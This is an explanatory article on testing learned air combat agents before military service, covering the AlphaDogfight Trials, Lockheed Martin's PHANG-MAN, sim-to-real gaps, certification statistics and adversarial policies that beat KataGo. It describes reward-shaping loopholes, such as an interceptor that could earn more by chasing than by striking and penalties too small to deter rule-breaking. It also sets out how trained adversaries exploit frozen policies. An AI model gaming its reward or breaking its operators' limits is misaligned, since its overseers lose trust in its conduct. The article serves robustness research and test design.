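# Robustness and operational readiness of learned air combat agents before military service

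## Learned air combat agents and what readiness for service means

A learned air combat agent is a computer program that controls a combat aircraft and whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers have tried to automate air combat since the early 1950s. Traditionally, they interviewed pilots, built a model of how pilots decide, and coded that model as a script of if-then rules. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes this process as laborious and prone to losing expert knowledge. Trained agents beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. By July 2026 an agent was flying a modified F-16 under human supervision, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis,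 2026) reports that in November uncrewed jets flew in formation and carried out long-range combat tactics.

All of these flights were tests. An air force needs a different kind of evidence before it sends such an agent into combat with an ordinary squadron, and the kind it needs depends on how the agent acquired its behavior.

### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (where the aircraft are, how fast they are moving) and returns an action (turn left, slow down). A simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, the reward. The function that turns observations into actions is the policy. It is usually a neural network, a large web of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward. Formally, the aim is the policy π with the highest expected total:

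$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step t, $a_t$ is the action, R is the reward, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Small changes to γ matter. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for a drone that intercepts other drones. At 50 decisions a second, this extends the period over which rewards count significantly from about two seconds to about twenty.

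A plain example comes from Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, who trained simulated F-16s to fight two against two. The observation holds, for each pair of aircraft, the distance, the difference in airspeed and a measure of who is pointing at whom. The action is a heading and an airspeed, which the aircraft holds for about five seconds. The main part of the reward, for one aircraft on each side, comes down to

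$$r = \frac{\theta_{\text{opponent}} - \theta_{\text{own}}}{180^\circ}$$

where θ is the angle between an aircraft's nose and the direction to the other aircraft. Sitting behind an opponent and pointing straight at it earns 1, the reverse earns −1, and a head-on meeting earns 0. With more aircraft, the reward averages this over every pairing. The best of four training algorithms needed six to seven hours, and Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres that nobody had programmed.

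In the simulator for DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent scored only while its opponent was inside a two-degree cone, 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. An untrained agent may never reach that position, and so may never receive a reward to learn from. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, therefore added smaller rewards for good position and for closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low or overshooting. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. Suppose an interceptor receives a small reward at every step for keeping its target in the middle of the camera picture. A hit ends the exercise and stops these rewards, so the interceptor may collect the most reward by following the target and never striking. Van Hamersveld and colleagues prevented this by adding a bonus for interception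 proportional to the time remaining, which makes the total reward for an early hit larger than that for a long chase.

The agent also needs opponents to train against. Scripted opponents are the easy choice, but a policy that has met only a few scripts tends to learn their particular weaknesses, and *AgilePE* (2026) notes that such policies generalise poorly to strategies they have not seen. Dantas and colleagues name the same risk in their own results, since their opponents never adapted. The usual remedy is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. However, an agent can overfit to its latest rival and forget how to beat older ones, and training then cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, without general improvement. Developers counter this by keeping a pool of past versions and drawing the difficult ones more often.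 Pope and colleagues used thirty different opponents in addition to self-play, and capped the chance of drawing any one of them at 11.7%. These methods do not guarantee a policy without exploitable weaknesses. In a fighting video game, an opponent trained for the purpose learned to beat every policy that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Flying hundreds of thousands of trial engagements in real jets is not feasible, so nearly all training happens in simulation. This creates a sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's behaviour in simulation and in a real aircraft.

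A learned agent's performance can change with the hardware it runs on, even before flight testing. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. Because the agent made fifty decisions a second, these differences compounded and, in some engagements, turned a win into a loss. The team suspected differences in rounding and retrained its policies on truncated numbers to make results consistent across processors.

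The differences are larger in flight. Van Hamersveld and colleagues measured their drone's aerodynamics in three flights and got a fair fit for lift but a very poor one for sideways force. Rather than perfect the model, they trained the policy across a range of aircraft, varying the parameters by up to 30%, and added simulated camera noise, delays and temporary loss of vision. The policy later intercepted real manoeuvring targets. The trouble outdoors came from the vision software, which struggled to pick out a thin aircraft from behind against a cluttered background, and the team had to test the controller on virtual targets first.

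Sensing may be the largest part of the gap for a fighter. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that agents on the Air Force's experimental X-62A received the opponent's position and motion directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. An operational aircraft would have to infer that information from radar and infrared sensors that drop out, give ambiguous ranges or raise false alarms, possibly without satellite navigation.

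### Within and beyond visual range

Combat within visual range, or dogfighting, is close combat in which pilots can see each other. Each aircraft mostly tries to get behind the other without losing the speed it needs for the next turn. Decisions come many times a second and their results show almost at once, which suits trial-and-error learning. Researchers often simplify the problem further. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, leaves missiles out of its dogfights because a guided long-range weapon could remove the reason to close in.

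In combat beyond visual range, aircraft use sensors and missiles to fight opponents too far away to see. Dantas and colleagues started their engagements 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. A pilot or agent has to decide whether a radar track is good enough to act on, when to fire one of its few missiles, how long to keep supporting that missile in flight, and how to evade any missiles fired in return. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), which presents a simulator built for this kind of combat, describes these decisions as delayed in effect and often irreversible. This makes learning harder, because a loss may result from a choice made minutes earlier. It also makes an agent's decisions harder to judge, because firing at a doubtful track may look sensible until the missile arrives, whereas any pilot watching a dogfight can recognize a bad turn. Mock dogfights between AI-enabled systems are now routine,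 according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and combat beyond visual range is the next step.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

"The AI flies the plane" can refer to flight autonomy, the software that keeps an uncrewed aircraft stable, navigates it and lands it, or to mission autonomy, the software that chooses tactics and carries out a commander's orders. The US Air Force uses separate suppliers for the two on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) lists Collins Aerospace and Shield AI as suppliers of the mission software for jets built by General Atomics and Anduril.

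Learning is mostly used for mission functions, and seldom for all of them. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the policy picks changes of heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire, while conventional controllers move the control surfaces. This lets one policy command several types of aircraft, but with limited success. A policy trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its engagements when it flew four other types, even with controllers adapted to each. Dantas and colleagues limited the learned part further. Their aircraft follow a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of rules, and the trained policy replaces only the branch for engaging an opponent. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats, patrol, formation flying and the return to base remain hand-written, which keeps most of the system open to inspection.

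Pope and colleagues gave their agent more direct control, letting it set the stick, rudder and throttle inputs 50 times a second. Its commands still went to the F-16's flight control system, ordinary engineered software that the aircraft needs to fly because its airframe is deliberately unstable. Only van Hamersveld and colleagues let a network drive the control surfaces directly, and they did so on a small drone, where a crash costs far less.

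Reliability is a practical reason to leave basic flying to conventional code. Search tested whether two kinds of trained network could steer a simulated F-16 down a tunnel four wingspans wide. Neither managed it reliably, but a simple autopilot did. Search advises choosing the simplest and most reliable method that will do the task, and for holding a course or landing, that is rarely a trained policy.

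### Four questions about readiness

Whether an agent is ready for service comes down to four questions.

1. Does the agent fly safely? It has to stay clear of the ground and of other aircraft, and within the limits of its own airframe, even when a sensor fails or a fight develops in a way that training never covered.
2. Does it win against opponents it has never met? This is the combat side of robustness, which means how well performance and safety hold up when opponents, sensors or conditions differ from those in training. A real enemy will differ on purpose.
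3. Does it obey orders and rules? A commander may forbid an area, withhold permission to fire or call off an attack halfway.
4. Can its developers prove these things to an approving authority? The people who sign did not build the agent, and they cannot read its reasons off a table of network weights.

Developers can write a rule into the reward, but this does not guarantee that the agent will obey it. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 5 points when its agent leaves the permitted area, enough that shooting down two opponents and then crossing the boundary still gives a negative total. It deducts only 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft, which any commander would consider the worse offence. The boundary penalty is higher because crossings may be rarer in training and would otherwise have little influence. Developers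 choose reward values to make training work, and if breaking a rule earns more points than the penalty removes, training pushes the agent towards breaking it.

### Testing and approval

Air forces gather evidence in stages, starting with developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification. Engineers and test pilots fly the system under controlled conditions and widen those conditions as their confidence grows. Search describes how the X-62A agents moved from software-only simulation to simulation that included the aircraft's hardware, and then to live flight. The agents built by Dantas and colleagues have flown only in simulation and have not begun developmental testing.

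Operational testing then determines whether ordinary units can use the system in realistic combat conditions, with their own crews and maintenance, against an opponent that is trying to win. An agent can meet its entire specification and still fail this testing, because a specification covers only the conditions its writers anticipated.

Airworthiness approval is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft can fly safely within stated limits, such as those on speed, altitude, weight and airspace. It does not cover the aircraft's ability to win fights.

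### Why a win rate is not enough

Developers most often report how many engagements their agent won. Pope and colleagues published enough detail to show how much that figure leaves out. The version they entered in the 2020 contest had fought 100 engagements against each of three reference opponents, winning 64, 62 and 65. Its losses varied more, at 15, 26 and 16, and the rest were draws. Five of the 62 wins came when the opponent dropped below the minimum altitude, not from a successful shot. All three opponents came from the team's own earlier work, so the average win rate does not show how the agent would perform against an enemy who has studied it and is looking for an approach it handles badly.

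Safety failures are even harder to see in an average win rate. An early version of the same agent lost 45 of 100 engagements against one opponent, five of them because it flew below the minimum altitude, although its reward penalised low flight. The win rate counts those five like any other defeat, but with real aircraft they could be five crashes. A version that lost only those five fights would still have a 95% win rate. Rule violations don't affect the win rate at all, because a kill outside the permitted area still counts as a kill.

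Proving to an authority that an agent's mishap rate is low enough would take an impractical number of real flights. Search contrasts the 80% or 90% success that may satisfy users of image recognition with US Air Force test guidance, under which a "medium" likelihood of a mishap is one in 10,000 and a "negligible" one is one in 10 million. If an agent completes n independent trials without a mishap, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. A hundred engagements without a mishap rule out only rates above about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 engagements without a mishap, or 2,500 flying hours at five minutes each. Sun and Tan's simulator runs a one-against-one fight about 100 times faster than real time. At that speed, one desktop computer could complete 30,000 engagements in about a day, but the results would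 describe the simulated aircraft rather than the real one the authority has to decide about.

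## The AlphaDogfight Trials: five wins over a human pilot in simulation

The AlphaDogfight Trials competition ran from September 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one dogfights with guns, and the winning agent then fought a human pilot. DARPA set the trials up to reduce the risk in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme that aimed to put such agents on real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the work from APL's side.

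DARPA wanted entrants from outside the usual defence contractors, and the field ranged from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. The winner, Heron Systems, had 30 employees, according to Trevithick (2020) in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, recalled in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* that the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft at the first trial, in November 2019. By the second, in January 2020, he said, pilots saw something close to basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns and positioning of a one-against-one fight.

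### Practice opponents and the final

APL gave the teams increasingly difficult opponents. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" changed height and speed slightly on a timer and ignored the other aircraft. "BUD FSM" had a scripted response for each of a few combat situations. An agent like this might brake hard when an opponent closed in from behind, so that the opponent flew past. The most capable, "AlphaMav0", learned by self-play without human examples and stood in for an expert pilot.

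In self-play, APL's newest agent fought frozen earlier versions of itself until its win ratio reached a set level. APL then froze a copy, added it to the store of opponents and made the task slightly harder, moving in steps from an easy exercise to the full dogfight. DeMay and colleagues preferred this to reward shaping, which in their view fixes part of the solution in advance.

To match the learner with opponents near its own level, APL used Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the form most people use today, an agent rated $R_A$ has an expected score against one rated $R_B$ of

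$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, two agents with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points raises the leader's to about 0.76. After each fight, the ratings change to bring the expected score closer to the actual result. Elo ratings work well for choosing training opponents but are a poor guide to robustness. If A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three can end up with the same rating even though each has an opponent that defeats it. Researchers later found Go programs with superhuman ratings that lost to opponents trained against them.

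The final event took place online over three days in August 2020. The teams first fought APL's agents, then each other, and the best four advanced to a knockout. Each knockout match had 20 fights, which started from positions that gave neither side an advantage. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the last match. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), Heron's agent, Falco, made 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times.

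Falco then met "Banger", an Air National Guard pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and a recent graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met, and Banger never got off a shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* notes that Banger lasted longer in each successive round. In the fifth, Banger took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, a sensible tactic because Heron's agents had flown below it in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had concentrated on fixing this fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit.

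### How the simulator scored a gun attack

Fifty times a second, the simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Engineers call this perfect state information. There was no gun to fire either. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside the two-degree cone ahead of its nose, so it had to point within one degree of the target. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, give the rate of damage at a distance of d feet as

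$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{per second}, \qquad 500 \le d \le 3000$$

and zero at any other distance. The rate is 1.0 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and nothing at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

If full health is 1, a kill takes one second at 500 feet and 2.5 seconds at 2,000. Pope and colleagues do not give the full-health value, and one of their remarks fits badly with this scale: some training fights ended a single step after the first hit, which at 50 steps a second would be far too soon. The head-on fights in the final fit it much better. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of v feet per second and one keeps its nose on the other all the way in. The total damage it does is

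$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - d}{2500}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{v} = \frac{1250}{v}$$

This equals 1 when v is 1,250 feet per second, or about 740 knots (370 knots for each aircraft). At that speed, one accurate head-on pass lasting two seconds is just enough for a kill. If both agents aim equally well, both are nearly dead by the end. Pope and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the final against Heron. Their agent usually died in the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Heron's agent often finished with little health left. A full-health value near 1 is therefore a reasonable interpretation, but not a certain one.

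The formula includes distance but not angle, so a hit from straight ahead counts as much as one from behind at the same distance. Pilots learn to get behind an opponent, who can't shoot back from there, but this may take several turns. From a neutral start, a head-on pass is possible within seconds. It is a poor choice when the two sides are evenly matched, but it strongly favors a side that aims better.

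Heron's agent aimed better than Lockheed Martin's. Benjamin Bell, its lead developer, told Aviation Week that it flew more smoothly because it adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs fifty times. Both agents did damage in nose-to-nose passes, but the nose of Lockheed's aircraft repeatedly strayed outside the one-degree limit for doing damage for fractions of a second, and Heron gained its lead in those moments.

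Bell also credited the training, which took about five weeks and used a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and network designs. Heron put the total at at least four billion training examples, which Aviation Week compares to 30 years of flying. Thirty years is less than a billion seconds, so each example was presumably a single moment, not a whole fight. Bell thought the league made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent it met. Apart from the pilot, those opponents were all programs built for the same simulator and scoring rule, and the final had no round against an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished agent.

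### The rules human pilots train under

Banger had spent years learning not to make the nose-to-nose gun attacks that Falco relied on. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), which took effect six weeks before the final, requires pilots in mock combat to stay at least 500 feet apart. They must also stop a gun attack inside 9,000 feet if the aspect angle, which measures the attacker's position relative to the target's tail, exceeds 135 degrees. An angle of zero is directly behind the target and 180 degrees is head-on, so every nose-to-nose gun pass in the trials would have broken this rule. The rules also set a minimum height of 5,000 feet for unrestricted manoeuvring, five times the simulator's minimum. The U.S. Air Force (2022) kept the separation and aspect limits when it reissued the rules.

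The simulator imposed neither limit, and Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The scoring formula gives the most damage per second at 500 feet, which is also the minimum separation for training flights. At a closing speed of 740 knots, aircraft 500 feet apart are 0.4 seconds from impact. The Center for Public Integrity adds that a pilot who destroys an opponent at such close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. In the simulator, the fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, so wreckage posed no risk to the agents.

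The wins still matter for combat, because the training limits exist to prevent accidents in peacetime and would not apply in a war. Banger thought the habits these limits create were a real handicap, and said they would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot in combat. An air force might accept a near-collision for an uncrewed jet that it is willing to lose, but it couldn't accept one in a test with a person in the other cockpit. An agent that wins this way therefore has to learn to fight differently before anyone can check its performance in live exercises.

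### Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent

PHANG-MAN, the agent developed by Pope and colleagues, has the fullest public description of any entry. It uses four neural networks. Three are low-level policies, each able to fly a complete fight, and the fourth, the policy selector, selects which of the three is in control.

In flight, the agent repeats a short cycle.

1. The simulator supplies the state of both aircraft, 50 times a second.
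2. At every fifth step, or ten times a second, the selector reads a reduced set of these values, such as distance and pointing angles, and picks one low-level policy.
3. That policy sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands at every step until the selector picks another.

The three policies differ mainly in their rewards and in where their training fights began.

| Low-level policy | What its reward favours | Starting positions in training | Resulting behaviour |
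|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | A position close behind the opponent's tail | Half random, half in gun range | Works towards a position the opponent cannot escape |
| Aggressive shooter | Pointing at the opponent, with more for close shots | All in gun range, half attacking and half defending | Takes the most damaging shots and risks a counter-attack |
| Conservative shooter | Pointing at the opponent, with equal value at any range | Same as the aggressive shooter | Holds a scoring position even when it earns little, and evades harder |

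The rewards for the two shooter policies do not depend on which way the opponent is facing, so both learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Each of the three low-level policies trained for up to a month. The team then froze them so that the selector would not have to learn to choose among changing policies, and trained the selector for up to a week.

The agent first faced easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than it lost, the team added harder ones: earlier versions of the agent, single low-level policies, and agents built to imitate rival teams. The team also tracked results against each opponent separately. When one opponent kept forcing the agent below the minimum altitude, for example, the team knew it needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

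No low-level policy was best in every situation. The aggressive shooter did better when a fight began head-on with an attacking position, and the control-zone policy did better from neutral starts, where manoeuvring for position mattered. Results also varied with the opponent's style. Out of 100 fights, the conservative shooter won an average of 28 against the more aggressive versions of the full agent and 22 against the more defensive ones. The aggressive shooter did slightly worse against the aggressive versions, winning 19, than against the defensive ones, winning 22. These gaps are small and may be partly due to chance, but they are consistent with the team's observation that performance was sensitive to both opponent and starting position.

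The selector reduced this dependence. Against each opponent, the combined agent won at least as often as the best single policy, and against many it won much more often. Some dependence remained, however. The version Lockheed Martin entered had the best overall record against three test opponents. A later version raised its margin of wins over losses against the conservative shooter from 36 to 43, but its margin against the aggressive shooter fell from 49 to 36. Testing against only the conservative shooter would have made the later version look like an improvement.

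In the final, PHANG-MAN showed a weakness that Pope and colleagues trace to their own training methods. It scored 7% more hits than Heron's agent, Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, PHANG-MAN tended to stop attacking and prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. When PHANG-MAN survived the first pass, it generally gained the better position. During training, the team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooters longer exchanges to learn from, and the developers suspect that PHANG-MAN therefore learned tactics suited to long fights. It also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could not detect when one more second of fire would finish the fight. Months of training against thirty opponents had not revealed how much this habit of breaking off would hurt it against a more aggressive one.

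### The rounding error that changed winners

The differences of one part in a million that Lockheed Martin's developers found between graphics processors turned some wins into losses and some losses into wins. This could happen because each of the agent's outputs moves the aircraft slightly, and the aircraft's new position becomes part of the next input. At 50 steps a second, this happens 15,000 times in a five-minute fight, and the simulated F-16 soon drifts away from the path it would have followed on the other processor. Damage depends on whether the nose is within a one-degree limit, so a slightly different path can turn a miss into a hit.

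The developers fixed this by truncating the inputs to six decimal places and the control outputs to two, so outputs of 0.4312345 and 0.4312355 both become 0.43. Truncation did not noticeably hurt the agent's performance. Its summed margin of wins over losses against the three test opponents was 111 without truncation and 116 when every network used it.

Truncation makes disagreements rare but can't rule them out. Outputs of 0.4299998 and 0.4300008 differ by only one millionth, yet they truncate to 0.42 and 0.43. If output values are spread evenly, two outputs this close will truncate differently about once in 10,000 values. With four controls and 50 steps a second, that is roughly once every 50 seconds of flight.

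Because the changes went in both directions, the agent's average win rate may have barely moved, but the changes make testing harder. If an agent flies into the ground in one fight, engineers need to replay that fight to find out why, and the crash may not happen on another processor. Test results therefore apply to a network and its hardware together, and an air force that replaces an aircraft's computer would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

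### How much five wins can support

Five wins are weak statistical evidence. An agent that wins each fight with probability p wins five in a row with probability p⁵, which falls below 5% only when p is below about 0.55. The score alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that Falco would beat this pilot in more than about 55% of such fights. This calculation also assumes that the fights were independent, but Banger was learning from one fight to the next, while Falco's policy stayed fixed during the event. An enemy air force would have more than five attempts to find a way to beat a fixed policy.

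Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also beat a weapons instructor course graduate 5–0, after losing 16 of 20 fights to Heron. PHANG-MAN and Falco have different designs and quite different styles, so the 5–0 result doesn't depend on anything special to Falco. This strengthens the case that reinforcement learning can produce expert-level dogfighting in this simulator. It also suggests that the simulator's conditions favoured the programs.

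Perfect state information was probably the largest of those advantages. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who commentated on the final, called Heron's aim superhuman but said in Aviation Today (2020) that nobody has such information in real operations. Falco's best tactic, shooting at close range, was also the one most exposed to sensor error. One degree of the cone is about 52 feet at a distance of 3,000 feet but only 9 feet at 500, so an agent whose sensors misplaced the opponent by 10 feet sideways would miss at 500 feet, where the formula gives the most damage.

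APL designed the virtual-reality cockpit to show Banger, the human pilot, the same kind of information that the agent received, including range, closing speed and a marker for an opponent out of view. This display gave more help than a real cockpit would, but Banger still had to read it. Banger also had the advantage of not feeling the acceleration of hard turns, which would have made a real fight more tiring.

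Neither side had missiles, wingmen or orders to follow, and Verdict compared the format to a Second World War dogfight. The minimum altitude was the only safety rule, and not every finalist kept to it. One of the four crashed three times on the last day.

The trials answered DARPA's question. Programs had beaten expert pilots in simulation before. Pope and colleagues cite one from 2016 that used fuzzy logic, a method based on graded rules, to defeat a weapons school graduate. The AlphaDogfight agents learned to handle the stick and throttle of a detailed F-16 model themselves, and most teams had competent dogfighters in less than a year. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well, and thought machines were still far from the broader judgement needed to manage a battle.

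As the competition opened, David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek was more careful, restricting the result to "this limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Javorsek also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even a perfect system would take about ten years to put into a fighter such as the F-15 or F-16.

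## Superhuman Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Nobody at the AlphaDogfight Trials trained an opponent specifically to beat the winning agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) ran that test in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. The opponent beat KataGo in 97% of games but lost to a novice. This is the clearest evidence that a self-play agent can beat experts and still lose to a weak but unfamiliar opponent.

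An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to defeat one particular agent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated the idea with simulated humanoids in a game where a runner had to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while one trained against that specific runner won 86% of the time without ever standing up, because the sight of it on the ground disrupted the runner's network. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. These humanoids performed below human level, so perhaps only weak agents failed this way, and KataGo provided a much harder test.

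### How the attack on KataGo worked

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that explores what might follow. Programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo is comparable to a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

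Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They call this gray-box access. They kept KataGo fixed while they trained the adversary.

1. The adversary started with a random network, so it inherited nothing from KataGo.
2. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. This trained it to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
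3. When it searched ahead, it used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Whenever it won often enough, the team gave it a harder opponent. It began with early versions of KataGo, moved on to the latest one, and then faced that version with more and more search.

The first adversary won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

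Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. This adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network misjudges the ring's safety and usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary also beat the unpatched version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched far longer than it would in a normal game.

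| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 50 games, the true rate behind the 72% could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helped KataGo, but it wasn't a practical defense, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also took five games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

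Most amateurs beat this adversary because it makes poor moves from the start, falls far behind and depends on a trap that a human can easily see and avoid. A novice on the research team beat it. On a public server it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It was handicapped against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but the team doubted that a better model of human play would have helped it much.

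Self-play works best when skill is transitive, meaning a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) suggests that self-play agents may be vulnerable because they rely on this assumption. KataGo trained against copies of itself, which presumably misjudged rings of stones in the same way and so rarely punished the mistake.

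### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against a policy than it would against perfect play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{exp}(\sigma_i) = \max_{\sigma_{-i}} u_{-i}(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) - v^*_{-i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the policy under test, $\sigma_{-i}$ is any policy its opponent could use, $u_{-i}$ is the opponent's expected result, and $v^*_{-i}$ is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. A best response is an opponent policy that reaches the maximum. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½, and neither side starts with an advantage, $v^*_{-i}$ is ½ and exploitability ranges from 0 to 50 percentage points.

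Nobody can test an agent against every possible opponent in Go or in a dogfight, but the results of a trained adversary give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the two sides play each colour equally often, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better-trained adversary might succeed. For large games, *NashPG* (2025) estimates exploitability by freezing the finished policy and training a new opponent against it from scratch.

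*FightLadder* (2024) used this method in a fighting video game, where new opponents won about 94% of their fights against agents trained in a league. Those agents were still harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. Falco's league may have helped in the same way, but measuring how much would require training an opponent against the finished agent.

### Three dogfight policies in a cycle

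Suppose an air force has three dogfight policies, A, B and C. A beats B in 70% of fights, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. There are no draws, and each policy wins half its fights against a copy of itself.

| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

All three have the same average win rate and so the same Elo rating, although every fight between two of them is lopsided. An enemy that knows it will face A can choose C and win 70% of the time, so A's exploitability is 20 percentage points. B and C are equally exploitable.

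Now suppose the air force picks one of the three at random before each fight, with equal chances. If the enemy always flies A, its win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) = 0.5$$

The result is the same if the enemy flies B or C. None of the three can exploit the mixture, although each can exploit one policy in it. Some training methods build on this idea. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), for example, trains each new drone policy as an approximate best response to a mixture of earlier ones, then adds it to the pool.

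The mixture works only while the enemy can't tell which policy it is facing. If A has a recognisable opening turn, the enemy can switch to C's tactics mid-fight. The mixture also doesn't protect against a policy from outside the set. If a fourth policy, D, beats each of the three 90% of the time, it also beats the mixture 90% of the time, and the mixture's exploitability is at least 40 points. PHANG-MAN's results also varied with its opponent, so testers cannot assume that dogfighting skill is transitive.

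### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the hardened networks. It then won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, still with a form of the ring trap.

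*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, but new adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 version | Ring trap | 4,096 | 65% |
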